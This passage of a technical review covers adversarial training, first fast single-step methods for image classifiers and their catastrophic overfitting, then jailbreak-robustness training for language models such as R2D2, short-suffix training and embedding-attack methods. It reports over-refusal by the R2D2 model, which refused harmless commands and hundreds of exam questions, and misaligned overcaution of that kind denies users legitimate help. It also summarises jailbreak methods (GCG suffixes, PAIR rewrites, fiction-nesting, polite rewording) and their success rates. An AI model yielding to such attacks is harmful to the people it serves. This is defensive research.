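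The N-FGSM method treats noise as a change made to the training image before the attack begins. It shifts every colour value by a random amount of up to twice the budget, takes a full FGSM step from there, and does not clip the result to the budget. With a budget of 8, a value with noise of +13 can end up at +21. In the experiments, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and without clipping, the noise had to be stronger than in earlier methods to prevent the collapse. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with a third of the computation.

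This result counts against the view that random starts help mainly by shortening the perturbation. With a budget of 8, N-FGSM typically changes each colour value by about 12 if the noise and the gradient's sign are unrelated, compared with 8 under plain FGSM. Yet N-FGSM did not collapse. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around images at the end of training and found it about as undistorted as after GradAlign. Strong noise thus seems to make the loss more linear, so a longer step does less harm. Shortening the step and smoothing the loss may both work because they make the linear prediction more accurate.

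N-FGSM changes the problem being solved, because its training images can lie up to three times the perturbation budget from the originals, outside the set of allowed attacks. Its training loss can therefore be higher or lower than the worst-case loss over that set.

### Adjusting the step

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note that a collapsed network trained on FGSM steps of 8/255 could resist steps of 6/255 yet fail against smaller steps of 2/255. As a remedy, they set the step length from the curvature of the loss.

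Let g be the input gradient at the start of the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient at the end. The slope along the step begins at ‖g‖₁ and ends at p·g′. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate, so a step of length α should have had the length

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

For the earlier example, δ − 1.5δ², the slope is 1 at the start and −2 after a step of 1. Then r = −2 and α* = 1/3, which is where the maximum lies. SORA gets g′ with little extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights can continue down to the pixels. It keeps a running average of r over past batches and uses it to compute α* for the next batch, replacing α with a fixed number and capping α* at twice the budget. Each colour value then takes a step of random size between zero and α*.

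On CIFAR-10, the rule chose the longest permitted step almost throughout, so it had little to correct. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the step length kept changing, and the choice of method mattered far more:

| Training method | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| SORA | 35.5% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM's success on the usual datasets did not carry over. Teymourian and colleagues used each method's published settings, which might have put N-FGSM at a disadvantage. But when they searched for better settings for the older methods, either none worked on PathMNIST or the ones that did performed much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

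The SORA paper attributes the collapse partly to a lack of variety in the steps, but its ablation on PathMNIST gives this little support. Removing the random variation between colour values only lowered SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 45.4%. Accuracy fell to 17.2% without the curvature rule and to 34.1% when the step size was clamped.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, change the shape of the step instead. FGSM moves every colour value by the full budget, even where the slope is almost zero and its sign is close to arbitrary. Their attack uses

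$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

As p approaches infinity, this becomes FGSM. At p = 2, each change is proportional to its slope, and the perturbation is much shorter. With p fixed at 32 or more, training was more robust at first but still collapsed, only later. With p at 2 or 4, it did not collapse, but accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 20–40%. The threshold also varied, and on CIFAR-100, training already failed at p = 16.

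To prevent the collapse, the adaptive method chooses p separately for each image. It measures how many colour values carry the gradient by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which is 4 for four equal slopes and 1 if only one slope is non-zero. This number drops sharply at the collapse, and the method lowers p when the gradient is concentrated. It did not collapse in 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and it uses only about 2% more compute than FGSM. However, its best AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10, 49.6%, also needed a noisy start and a consistency penalty, so adapting the norm does not alone account for that result.

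On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a budget of 6/255, the adaptive method reached 19.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Mehouachi and Jabari compare this with earlier figures of 17.1% for N-FGSM, 16.5% for FGSM with a random start and 0.1% for plain FGSM. But in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet runs at the same budget, plain FGSM reached 20.6% and FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1%. They did not repeat these runs with other seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance or to differences in the training schedule. A single ImageNet run is weak evidence about which method is stable.

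### Reusing perturbations

Another way to save attack steps is to reuse the perturbations from earlier ones. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains on the same batch several times in a row, typically eight. Each backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so one pass updates the weights and the perturbation, and the next replay starts from the updated perturbation. The attack adds almost no computation, but the network trains on fewer different batches for the same compute budget.

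In the tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, free training with eight replays reached 45.9% accuracy at 8/255, slightly above FGSM with a random start. At 16/255, all five runs ended at zero accuracy. On SVHN, free training's accuracy at 8/255 varied by 12 points between seeds, and at 12/255 all five networks gave every image the same label. Free training therefore moved the collapse to larger budgets. It takes only one new attack step per weight update, and in that case the earlier bound gave a warm start no advantage.

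*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents ATTA, a method that stores a perturbation for every training image and continues the attack from it in the next epoch. To measure how much stored attacks weaken as the network trains, Zheng and colleagues built attacks on the networks saved after each of the three previous epochs and tried them on the current one. The attacks kept more than 93% of their strength by both of the paper's measures. On CIFAR-10, adding one attack step per epoch for ten epochs raised the loss as much as a 12-step attack started from scratch.

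Training normally crops and flips each image differently in every epoch, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with the image. ATTA records the transformation and reverses it before storing the perturbation. Early in training, the weights also change too quickly for stored perturbations to stay useful, so ATTA periodically discards them and starts again from small random ones. With one attack step per epoch, it reached robustness comparable to multi-step training on CIFAR-10 in about 2 hours instead of 33. These results came before Wong and colleagues described the collapse, and they do not show how ATTA behaves at larger budgets.

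*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* starts each FGSM attack from stored perturbations and adds a penalty, based on the old and new perturbations, to keep the new one from moving too far from its starting point. This combination prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments. A follow-up, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), also averages the network's past weights. Because both methods add other changes to the warm start, their success is not evidence that a warm start alone is enough.

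Storing perturbations can also take a lot of memory. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured a peak of 18.6 GB for prior-guided training on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM. A related method that starts from universal perturbations, which work on many images at once, also needed 4.6 GB. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.9%, compared with 19.6% for the prior-guided method.

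### Two steps, five steps or ten

The most direct repair is to take more attack steps during training, and the first few extra steps bring most of the benefit. Zheng and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one, three, five and ten PGD steps and tested them with a 20-step attack. Accuracy under that attack rose from 22.3% with one step to 41.4% with three, 43.6% with five and 47.1% with ten, while training time rose from about 7 hours to about 34.

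Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, ran a similar comparison at two budgets. They began with networks already trained on clean images and continued for 30 epochs. These are their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack:

| PGD steps in training | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.1% | 16.5% | 15 minutes |
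| 5 | 45.5% | 22.3% | 28 minutes |
| 10 | 45.4% | 22.6% | 50 minutes |

With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the result with two attack steps is within 1.3 points of the result with ten, and five steps do as well as ten. At 16/255, two steps fall 6 points short of ten, but five still nearly match ten. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100.

Two-step training can also collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs at 16/255, it averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, because only some seeds failed. The same thing happened on SVHN at 12/255, where it averaged 14.3%. Adding GradAlign raised these averages to 29.8% and 31.3%. Ten-step training did not collapse at any of these budgets.

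The step size can matter as much as the number of steps. With a budget of 8/255, two-step training from a random point reached 45.1% when each step was half the budget and 48.1% when each step was the full budget. Two-step training from the original image reached 48.4% with half-budget steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that poor step sizes explain why another group reported only 32.5% for a three-step baseline, even under a weaker test attack.

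Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also found a way to tell when extra steps are worth the computation. Their Frank-Wolfe attack computes an FGSM corner at each step and takes a weighted average of the corners found so far. If the gradient's signs stay the same, every corner is the same and later steps don't change the average. If many signs flip, the opposing changes partly cancel and the average moves away from the corner, towards the middle of the box. For example, after two equally weighted steps, a colour value whose gradient has changed sign returns to its original value.

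The length of the averaged perturbation therefore measures how much the gradient turns. In collapsed networks, more than 30% of the signs flipped between the first two steps, while in robust ones as few as 10% could flip. Checking the length revealed a collapse even though the two-step attack fooled the network only 16% of the time. The adaptive method runs this check on the first few batches of each epoch, then halves the number of steps if the perturbation is long and adds two if it is short. At 8/255 it reached 45.1% accuracy under AutoAttack in 17 minutes, nearly matching ten-step training in a third of the time. The best settings used few steps at first and somewhat more later, which fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that a rough attack is good enough early in training.

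### Robust overfitting

Ten-step training has a different problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020 as robust overfitting. As training continues, accuracy on attacked test images slowly declines while the network remains robust on its training images. After a catastrophic collapse, however, multi-step attacks succeed on both training and test images. The ten-step run of Robey and colleagues looks like robust overfitting, since its robust accuracy ended about six points below that of its best checkpoint.

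Extra attack steps do not address this decline, because the attack on the training images is already strong. Training lowers the worst-case loss only on those images, so a network can nearly solve the min-max problem on them while getting worse on new ones.

Preventing the collapse does not prevent robust overfitting either. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for longer with FGSM and GradAlign, the network did not collapse, but its robust accuracy on test images fell slightly. Robust accuracy also declined gradually over 200 epochs with the adaptive-norm method of Mehouachi and Jabari. The usual remedy is to stop training at the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out images.

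### The methods under one protocol

Results from different papers are hard to compare because networks, schedules and test attacks differ. Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented about twenty methods. They trained each one for 100 epochs with three seeds and no extra data, and used the same network for every method on a given dataset. The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack for some of the methods. LIET removes information about the correct label from the attack's starting point, and NuAT penalises changes in the network's output near each image.

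| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 minutes |
| Free training | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 33 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 minutes |
| Prior-guided start | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 44 minutes |
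| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |

The best single-step methods now nearly match multi-step training. LIET is within half a point of it on both CIFAR datasets and level with it on Tiny-ImageNet, and takes 33–40% of the time. GradAlign no longer has much practical advantage, since N-FGSM is about as accurate and takes a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than multi-step training. NuAT has the highest single-step score on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets, which is another sign that stability on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other datasets.

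The comparison depends on weight averaging, which the single-step methods also used. Without averaging, multi-step PGD reached only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, so several single-step methods would seem to beat it easily. Averaging added 6 points, much more than Tsiligkaridis and Roberts gained at 8/255 by going from two attack steps to ten. At that budget, a stronger inner attack may no longer be the main way to improve robustness. However, the benchmark covers only one budget, and the earlier results at 16/255 showed a wider gap.

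Pan and Yao do not count collapsed runs, and collapses can go unnoticed because they keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. That checkpoint may predate a collapse, which is how plain FGSM can score 37.3% even though Pan saw it collapse with every seed.

ELLE, a relative of GradAlign that needs less compute, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. These figures are consistent with two networks at about 47% and one at about 3%. Under ten-step PGD, the attack used to select the checkpoint, ELLE averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so even the worst run must have looked fairly robust under that attack.

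## Experiments on language models: text attacks carried over between updates

In 2023, finding one optimised attack string for a language model could take hours on several GPUs. Early adversarial training for refusal therefore skipped the search and used attacks that people had already written. Later methods resumed the search but spread it over many updates, much like the image methods that store perturbations.

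### Training on a fixed set of attacks

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions. In some runs, 20% of the training examples were harmful prompts from a large collection written by human testers, which the model learned to refuse. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards, with and without an optimised attack.

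| Training | Request alone | Request with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% |
| Instructions mixed with harmful prompts | 94% | 96% |
| Ordinary instructions, then 500 steps with the mixture | 89% | 95% |

The harmful prompts made almost no difference under attack. But even the best of these models complied with 89% of harmful requests without an attack, so it had barely learned to refuse. The experiment is therefore little evidence of whether well-learned refusals would survive an optimised attack.

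Jain and colleagues also tried a stronger version, which made the harmful answers in the collection less likely as well as making refusals more likely. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When the share of harmful prompts was reduced to 10% or 5%, it repeated a single token. One likely reason is that this objective has no lower bound, so training can always reduce it further by making a harmful answer even less likely.

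Training on a fixed set of attacks involves no inner maximisation. The attacks do not change in response to the weights, so the attacks and the model cannot cycle, but training lowers the loss only on the prompts in the set.

### How R2D2 works

Mazeika and colleagues let the attacks respond to the model in Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). The method keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each of which pairs an attack prompt with a target, the harmful answer that the attack tries to produce. They started from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and made 500 updates. Each update has four steps:

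1. Draw 8 of the 180 test cases at random.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each against the current weights, starting from the stored text, and store the result. Each step tries several hundred token swaps and keeps the one that makes the target most likely.
3. Compute the away and toward losses on these eight cases, and a utility loss on ordinary conversations.
4. Change the weights to lower the sum of the three losses.

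After every 50 updates, the method also resets a random 20% of the pool, or 36 cases, so that their attacks start again.

The away loss, −log(1 − p(target)), cannot fall below zero, unlike the objective that ruined the 2023 models. It also shrinks quickly as the attack fails, from 0.69 when the target has a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. A stored attack that no longer works therefore adds almost nothing to this loss unless the five new GCG steps make it work again. The toward loss continues to increase the probability of refusal until refusal is nearly certain.

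The resets are there to make the attacks more diverse. They also reduce the risk that a stored attack stays on the wrong peak.

Storing the attacks cut the computation for the whole run from the 1,300 or more GPU-hours needed to build every test case from scratch to 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s).

### What the schedule implies

Each update draws 8 of the 180 cases at random, so a given case comes up every 22.5 updates on average, but about one gap in ten is longer than 50 updates. Over the whole run, a case comes up about 22 times and gets about 111 attack steps, not accounting for resets.

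The resets make most of these searches much shorter. If each reset picks its cases independently, only about 24 of the 180 cases are still on their original search at the final update, and the average attack in the pool has had about 50 steps since it last started from scratch.

In the earlier tracking example, a stored attack lost its advantage over a fresh start once 20 updates had passed, all moving the best attack in the same direction. With R2D2's average gap of 22.5 updates, the error bound after five attack steps rises from 2.9 to 3.2. If the updates moved the best attack in random directions, its total movement would grow only with the square root of the gap, and the same formula would give a bound of about 0.7, close to the 0.59 for a fresh start.

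None of these figures is an estimate for R2D2, because GCG swaps whole tokens, which violates the bound's assumptions. After a small change in the weights, the best suffix may be a completely different string, and a token swap that raises the loss may not bring the search closer to it. GCG also tries only a small share of the roughly 640,000 single-token swaps possible for a 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000.

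The real lag could therefore be smaller or larger than the example suggests. One could measure it by saving the model during training and comparing the stored attack on it, after the usual five steps, with an attack found by a long search from scratch. If the long search found much higher losses, the pool would be out of date.

### R2D2 under test

In early 2024, R2D2 resisted GCG better than any other model that Mazeika and colleagues tested. The attack succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, two models that Meta had trained for safety. This comparison favours R2D2, which had trained on the same kind of attack. R2D2 ranked third, behind both Llama 2 models, when results were averaged over a wider range of attacks.

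R2D2 training improved robustness to every attack in the comparison, but the gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request after seeing the target model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need several different attacks. Similarly, *MixAT* later found that models trained on a limited set of text attacks generalised poorly.

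Xhonneux and colleagues found more serious problems when they tested the same model. It refused the request "Tell me a story", but it told a story when they asked politely. It also refused a blunt request for bomb-making instructions and answered a polite one. These are their main results, with Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base without adversarial training, for comparison:

| Test | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 model |
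|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered under GCG | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered under PAIR | 87.5% | 40% or 60% |
| Harmful requests answered when worded politely | 52.5% | 12.5% |
| Harmless commands answered | 100% | 42.5% |

The paper gives PAIR's success rate as 40% in its text and 60% in its full results, or 16 and 24 of the 40 test requests. Both rates are lower than PAIR's rate against Zephyr 7B, but far above GCG's rate of zero against the R2D2 model. R2D2 training also helped with politely worded requests, but the 12.5% figure overstates the benefit because the automatic judge marked several harmful answers as safe.

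Xhonneux and colleagues trace the odd refusals to the wording of the training requests. Most were commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the model seems to have learned to refuse commands as well as harmful content. A better search over suffixes would not have corrected this, because suffixes don't change the wording of the request. The ordinary conversations in the utility data evidently didn't correct it either, though adding harmless commands to that data might have.

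Standard benchmarks largely did not reveal the over-refusal. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat version of Mistral 7B. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored slightly higher than Zephyr 7B. But evaluators usually omit the formatting that marks an MMLU question as part of a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues added this formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while Zephyr 7B refused none.

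The two papers also give different training figures for the model. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with 8 test cases each. Xhonneux and colleagues, citing the project's code repository, list 2,000 updates with 32 test cases and 224 ordinary conversations each. With a pool of 180, the second set of figures would mean that a case comes up every 5.6 updates and gets almost 1,800 attack steps, compared with 111 under the first.

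The reported running time fits the smaller settings better. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one of the larger updates on an A100. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours, but Mazeika and colleagues report 128. The choice of settings also affects comparisons of compute. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes through the model as one of their own methods, which trains on perturbed embeddings. With the original settings, the ratio would be about 19.

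### Training on shorter suffixes

Shortening the suffix also reduces the computation needed to solve the attacker's problem. Fu, Ding and colleagues argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) that a model can learn to resist suffixes of length M by training on suffixes whose length grows only like √M. If attackers used suffixes four times as long, the defender would need to double the length used in training.

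Their theorem concerns a much simpler model, a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the nonlinear functions of a real language model. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem followed by a new input, and the model predicts the answer for that input. The attacker appends M more examples and may shift each of their inputs by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. With d for the number of coordinates in each input, the expected error under attack satisfies

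$$\text{error} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The last term stays the same if the training length grows in proportion to the square root of the test length while N and d stay fixed. The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs, a special starting point for the weights, infinitely small training steps, and suffixes that are not much longer than the original prompt. The attacker's budget must grow like √d.

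The theorem does not imply that short suffixes train a model as well as long ones. For test suffixes of length 100, the fraction in the last term is 1 after training at length 10, but 0.0001 after training at length 100. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual errors may differ much less.

The theorem also does not show how much harm an unfinished search does. The inner maximisation is too hard to solve even in this simple model, so Fu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound and prove that training on this bound converges. GCG's unfinished search instead underestimates the maximum.

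Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG-generated suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then tested them against suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% in every case, even when the test suffixes were six times as long.

For GCG, the ASR also rose with the ratio √M_test/M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This is limited evidence for the square root in particular, because the ASR tends to rise with longer test suffixes and fall with longer training suffixes, so it would probably correlate with M_test/M_train too.

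The relationship was less consistent for attacks the models had not trained on. Llama-3-8B showed no significant correlation for any of the four other suffix attacks. For two of these attacks, most models already had an ASR close to zero, which left little variation to explain.

Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that do not use suffixes, PAIR and DeepInception, which hides the request inside layers of fiction. These are the results for Vicuna-7B:

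| Suffix tokens in training | Training time | ASR under PAIR | ASR under DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 84% | 76% |
| 5 | 10.2 hours | 53% | 39% |
| 10 | 11.3 hours | 48% | 15% |
| 20 | 13.8 hours | 42% | 0% |
| 30 | 16.0 hours | 50% | 0% |
| 40 | 18.2 hours | 44% | 0% |
| 50 | 20.4 hours | 55% | 0% |

Suffix training stopped DeepInception completely, so its protection can carry over to a very different attack. Against PAIR, most of the benefit came from the first five tokens. The test used only 100 requests, so the differences between the longer suffixes could largely be chance. Enlarging the set of suffixes did not fix the remaining weakness to rewritten requests.

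Shortening the suffixes also saves less computation than reusing stored attacks. Training Vicuna-7B with 20-token suffixes instead of 50-token ones cut the time by about a third, while R2D2, which reuses stored attacks, took about a tenth of the time needed to build its test cases from scratch.

### Keeping old attacks

R2D2 overwrites each stored attack with an improved version, so the model may later become vulnerable to an earlier version that is no longer in the pool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) kept the old versions. They trained language models as classifiers, for instance to recognise spam, and used GCG to find suffixes that changed the model's answer.

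In each round, the method attacks 200 examples using the current model and adds them to a pool. It then trains on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest clean. It is more likely to choose recent attacks and those with a high loss, but it can still choose older ones. The number of GCG steps rises from 8 to 64 over the run, because attacks of a fixed strength almost stopped working in later rounds.

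Howe and colleagues saved the model after every round and attacked the saved versions with new suffixes, which gives better evidence about cycling than a single test after training. On several tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Further training brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, and the gains also held against a 128-step search, twice the longest used in training. If the models had been forgetting earlier defences on a large scale, the ASR should have risen again in some rounds.

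The result may not carry over to refusal training, because a spam classifier has only two possible answers and the attacker and defender can use the same loss. The runs, which ranged from 5 rounds for the largest model to 60 for the smallest, were also too short to rule out a slow cycle. Because the method changes several things at once, the runs do not show that keeping old attacks prevented cycling.

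The strength of the training attack mattered more for larger models. Howe and colleagues also trained on suffixes of random tokens, which take much less compute to find, and tested the models with GCG. The ASR for small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but large models benefited less. The researchers suggest that small models can learn just from seeing unexpected suffixes, while larger ones need more sophisticated attacks to improve.

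Transfer also depended on where the attack text appeared. When Howe and colleagues moved it from the end of the prompt to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of the robustness they had gained, while smaller ones improved more slowly or not at all. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

### Compute and model size

Howe and colleagues trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round used more.

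Howe and colleagues also compared the defender's computation with the attacker's. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep the ASR at 2%. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double their computation. This advantage was smaller for larger models, and they suggest it could eventually reverse if the trend continues. They also note that training attacks that need less computation, such as perturbations of the model's internal activations, might shift the advantage towards the defender.

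Model size alone is not a reliable defence. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computation an attacker needs, tested versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacking the larger versions took more computation, but they were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak.

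## Experiments on language models: attacks on embeddings and hidden states

GCG has to test hundreds of token swaps at each step because tokens can't be changed by small amounts. But a language model turns each token into a vector before processing it, and an attacker who has the model's weights can change that vector by small amounts. Training on such attacks takes far less computation than training on text attacks. However, users can only send text, so the training is useful only if resistance to perturbed vectors carries over to text prompts.

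### A ball around each token

In Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, a token's embedding is a list of 2,048 numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker add a perturbation δᵢ of length at most ε to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. In most of their runs, ε was between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings. With a ten-token request, the attacker can adjust 20,480 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

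A ball this small probably contains no other token's embedding, so the attacker cannot turn one token into another. The attacker also cannot append a suffix. The ball therefore has little in common with the set that GCG searches, and even a perfect solution on the ball would not guarantee robustness to suffixes.

The attack takes ten signed gradient steps towards a particular harmful answer, the target, while staying inside the ball:

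$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p(\text{target}\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, so ten steps need 20 passes. The five GCG steps that R2D2 takes per test case need 2,570 passes.

### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues built two training methods on this attack. One of them, continuous adversarial training (CAT), combines toward, away and utility losses, as R2D2 does. CAT's fixed refusal is "Sorry, I can't do that", and seven of every eight training examples are ordinary conversations.

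CAT's away loss is log p(target), the same quantity that the attack raises. R2D2 uses −log(1 − p(target)), but with that loss Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Their loss for CAT has no lower bound, and neither did the objective that made the 2023 models of Jain and colleagues repeat "cannot". In early runs the away loss dominated training, and the models that lowered it most stopped answering harmless requests.

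They therefore added cut-offs. Once a loss falls below its cut-off, its slope drops to a thousandth of the original, so lowering it further barely reduces the training objective. (The paper prints the inequality reversed, but its description and values fit only this reading.) The usual cut-offs are −5 for the away loss (a target probability of about 0.7%) and 0.5 for the toward loss (a refusal probability of about 61%).

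The other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original, the reference model:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p(\text{refusal}\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\text{refusal}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(\text{target}\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\text{target}\mid x)}$$

Here p₀ is the reference model's probability. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the attacked model favours the refusal over the target about 7.4 times as strongly as the original model does without an attack. The loss rises again above 2, so the square acts as a cut-off. The reference model is given the clean request because training became unstable when Xhonneux and colleagues attacked its input too.

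They tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests:

| Model | Training | ASR under GCG | ASR under PAIR | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 70% | 27.5% | 5.76 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 4.64 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25% | 40% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 |
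| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 |

Robustness to perturbations within the ball carried over to GCG's suffixes, although the training included none. It carried over much less reliably to PAIR's rewritten requests, which still broke the CAT-trained Mistral model in 31 of 40 cases.

CAPO uses 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, as mentioned earlier, and CAT uses about 708 times fewer. The difference in running time can be far smaller. In *MixAT*, retraining CAT on Zephyr-7B took 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s, or about 13 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the 128 that Mazeika and colleagues reported for R2D2.

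### Training with a single step

Xhonneux and colleagues also used CAPO to train Gemma-2B with one attack step as long as the whole budget, the closest equivalent of FGSM training. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science tests.

| CAPO training | ASR under GCG | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
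| No attack | −2.5 | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 |
| One step | −62.5 | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| Ten steps | −52.5 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 |

The attack clearly matters, since the same training without it barely changed the ASR. The ASR was lower with one step than with ten (7.5% against 17.5%), but the difference is four requests out of 40, which could easily be chance. The one-step model also lost slightly more on all three tests of general ability.

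On CIFAR-10, FGSM training from the original image ends in collapse. There are several possible reasons why this run did not.

CAPO's run was short, at 360 updates, which is fewer than the 391 in one CIFAR-10 epoch with batches of 128. Plain FGSM training typically collapses after ten or twenty epochs, or thousands of updates. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained only LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices added to frozen weights, so training could change the model in fewer directions.

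CAPO's loss may also have helped. It stops increasing the model's preference for refusal once that preference reaches a target, and it keeps the model close to the reference model. Cross-entropy on images, by contrast, always decreases as confidence in the correct class increases.

A small budget is a less convincing explanation. If a signed step is scaled to 10% of the average embedding length, it changes each coordinate by about 10% of its typical size. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the colour values, so the two budgets are similar on this crude scale. The effectiveness of a single step depends on how much the loss curves inside the ball, which the budget alone does not determine.

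The evaluation could also have missed a collapse. Its 40 requests were enough to reveal a complete loss of robustness to GCG, since a return to the original model's rate would have meant 28 successes instead of 3. The more serious gap is that the one-step results cover only GCG, whereas the relevant test for catastrophic overfitting is a long embedding attack inside the ball. A model could resist GCG's suffixes and still fail that test.

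There was also only one reported run. One run without a collapse is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 95%, by the calculation Pan used for image classifiers.

### The correlation of 0.99

To support using embedding attacks as a substitute for text attacks, Xhonneux and colleagues compared the loss under each attack across several CAPO-trained Gemma models and found a correlation of 0.99, with a p-value of 0.0075. They do not state how many models they included, but the two figures fit only four. For four points of normally distributed data with no true relationship, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so the p-value is one minus the correlation's size. A correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, gives 0.0075. With seven models, the number they trained for a related comparison, the same correlation would have given a p-value hundreds of times smaller.

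Four points can line up by chance or because one extreme model determines the slope. These four models were also trained from the same base model by the same method, with different settings. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that embedding loss predicts robustness in other models, and no evidence about a model whose inner attack has stopped working.

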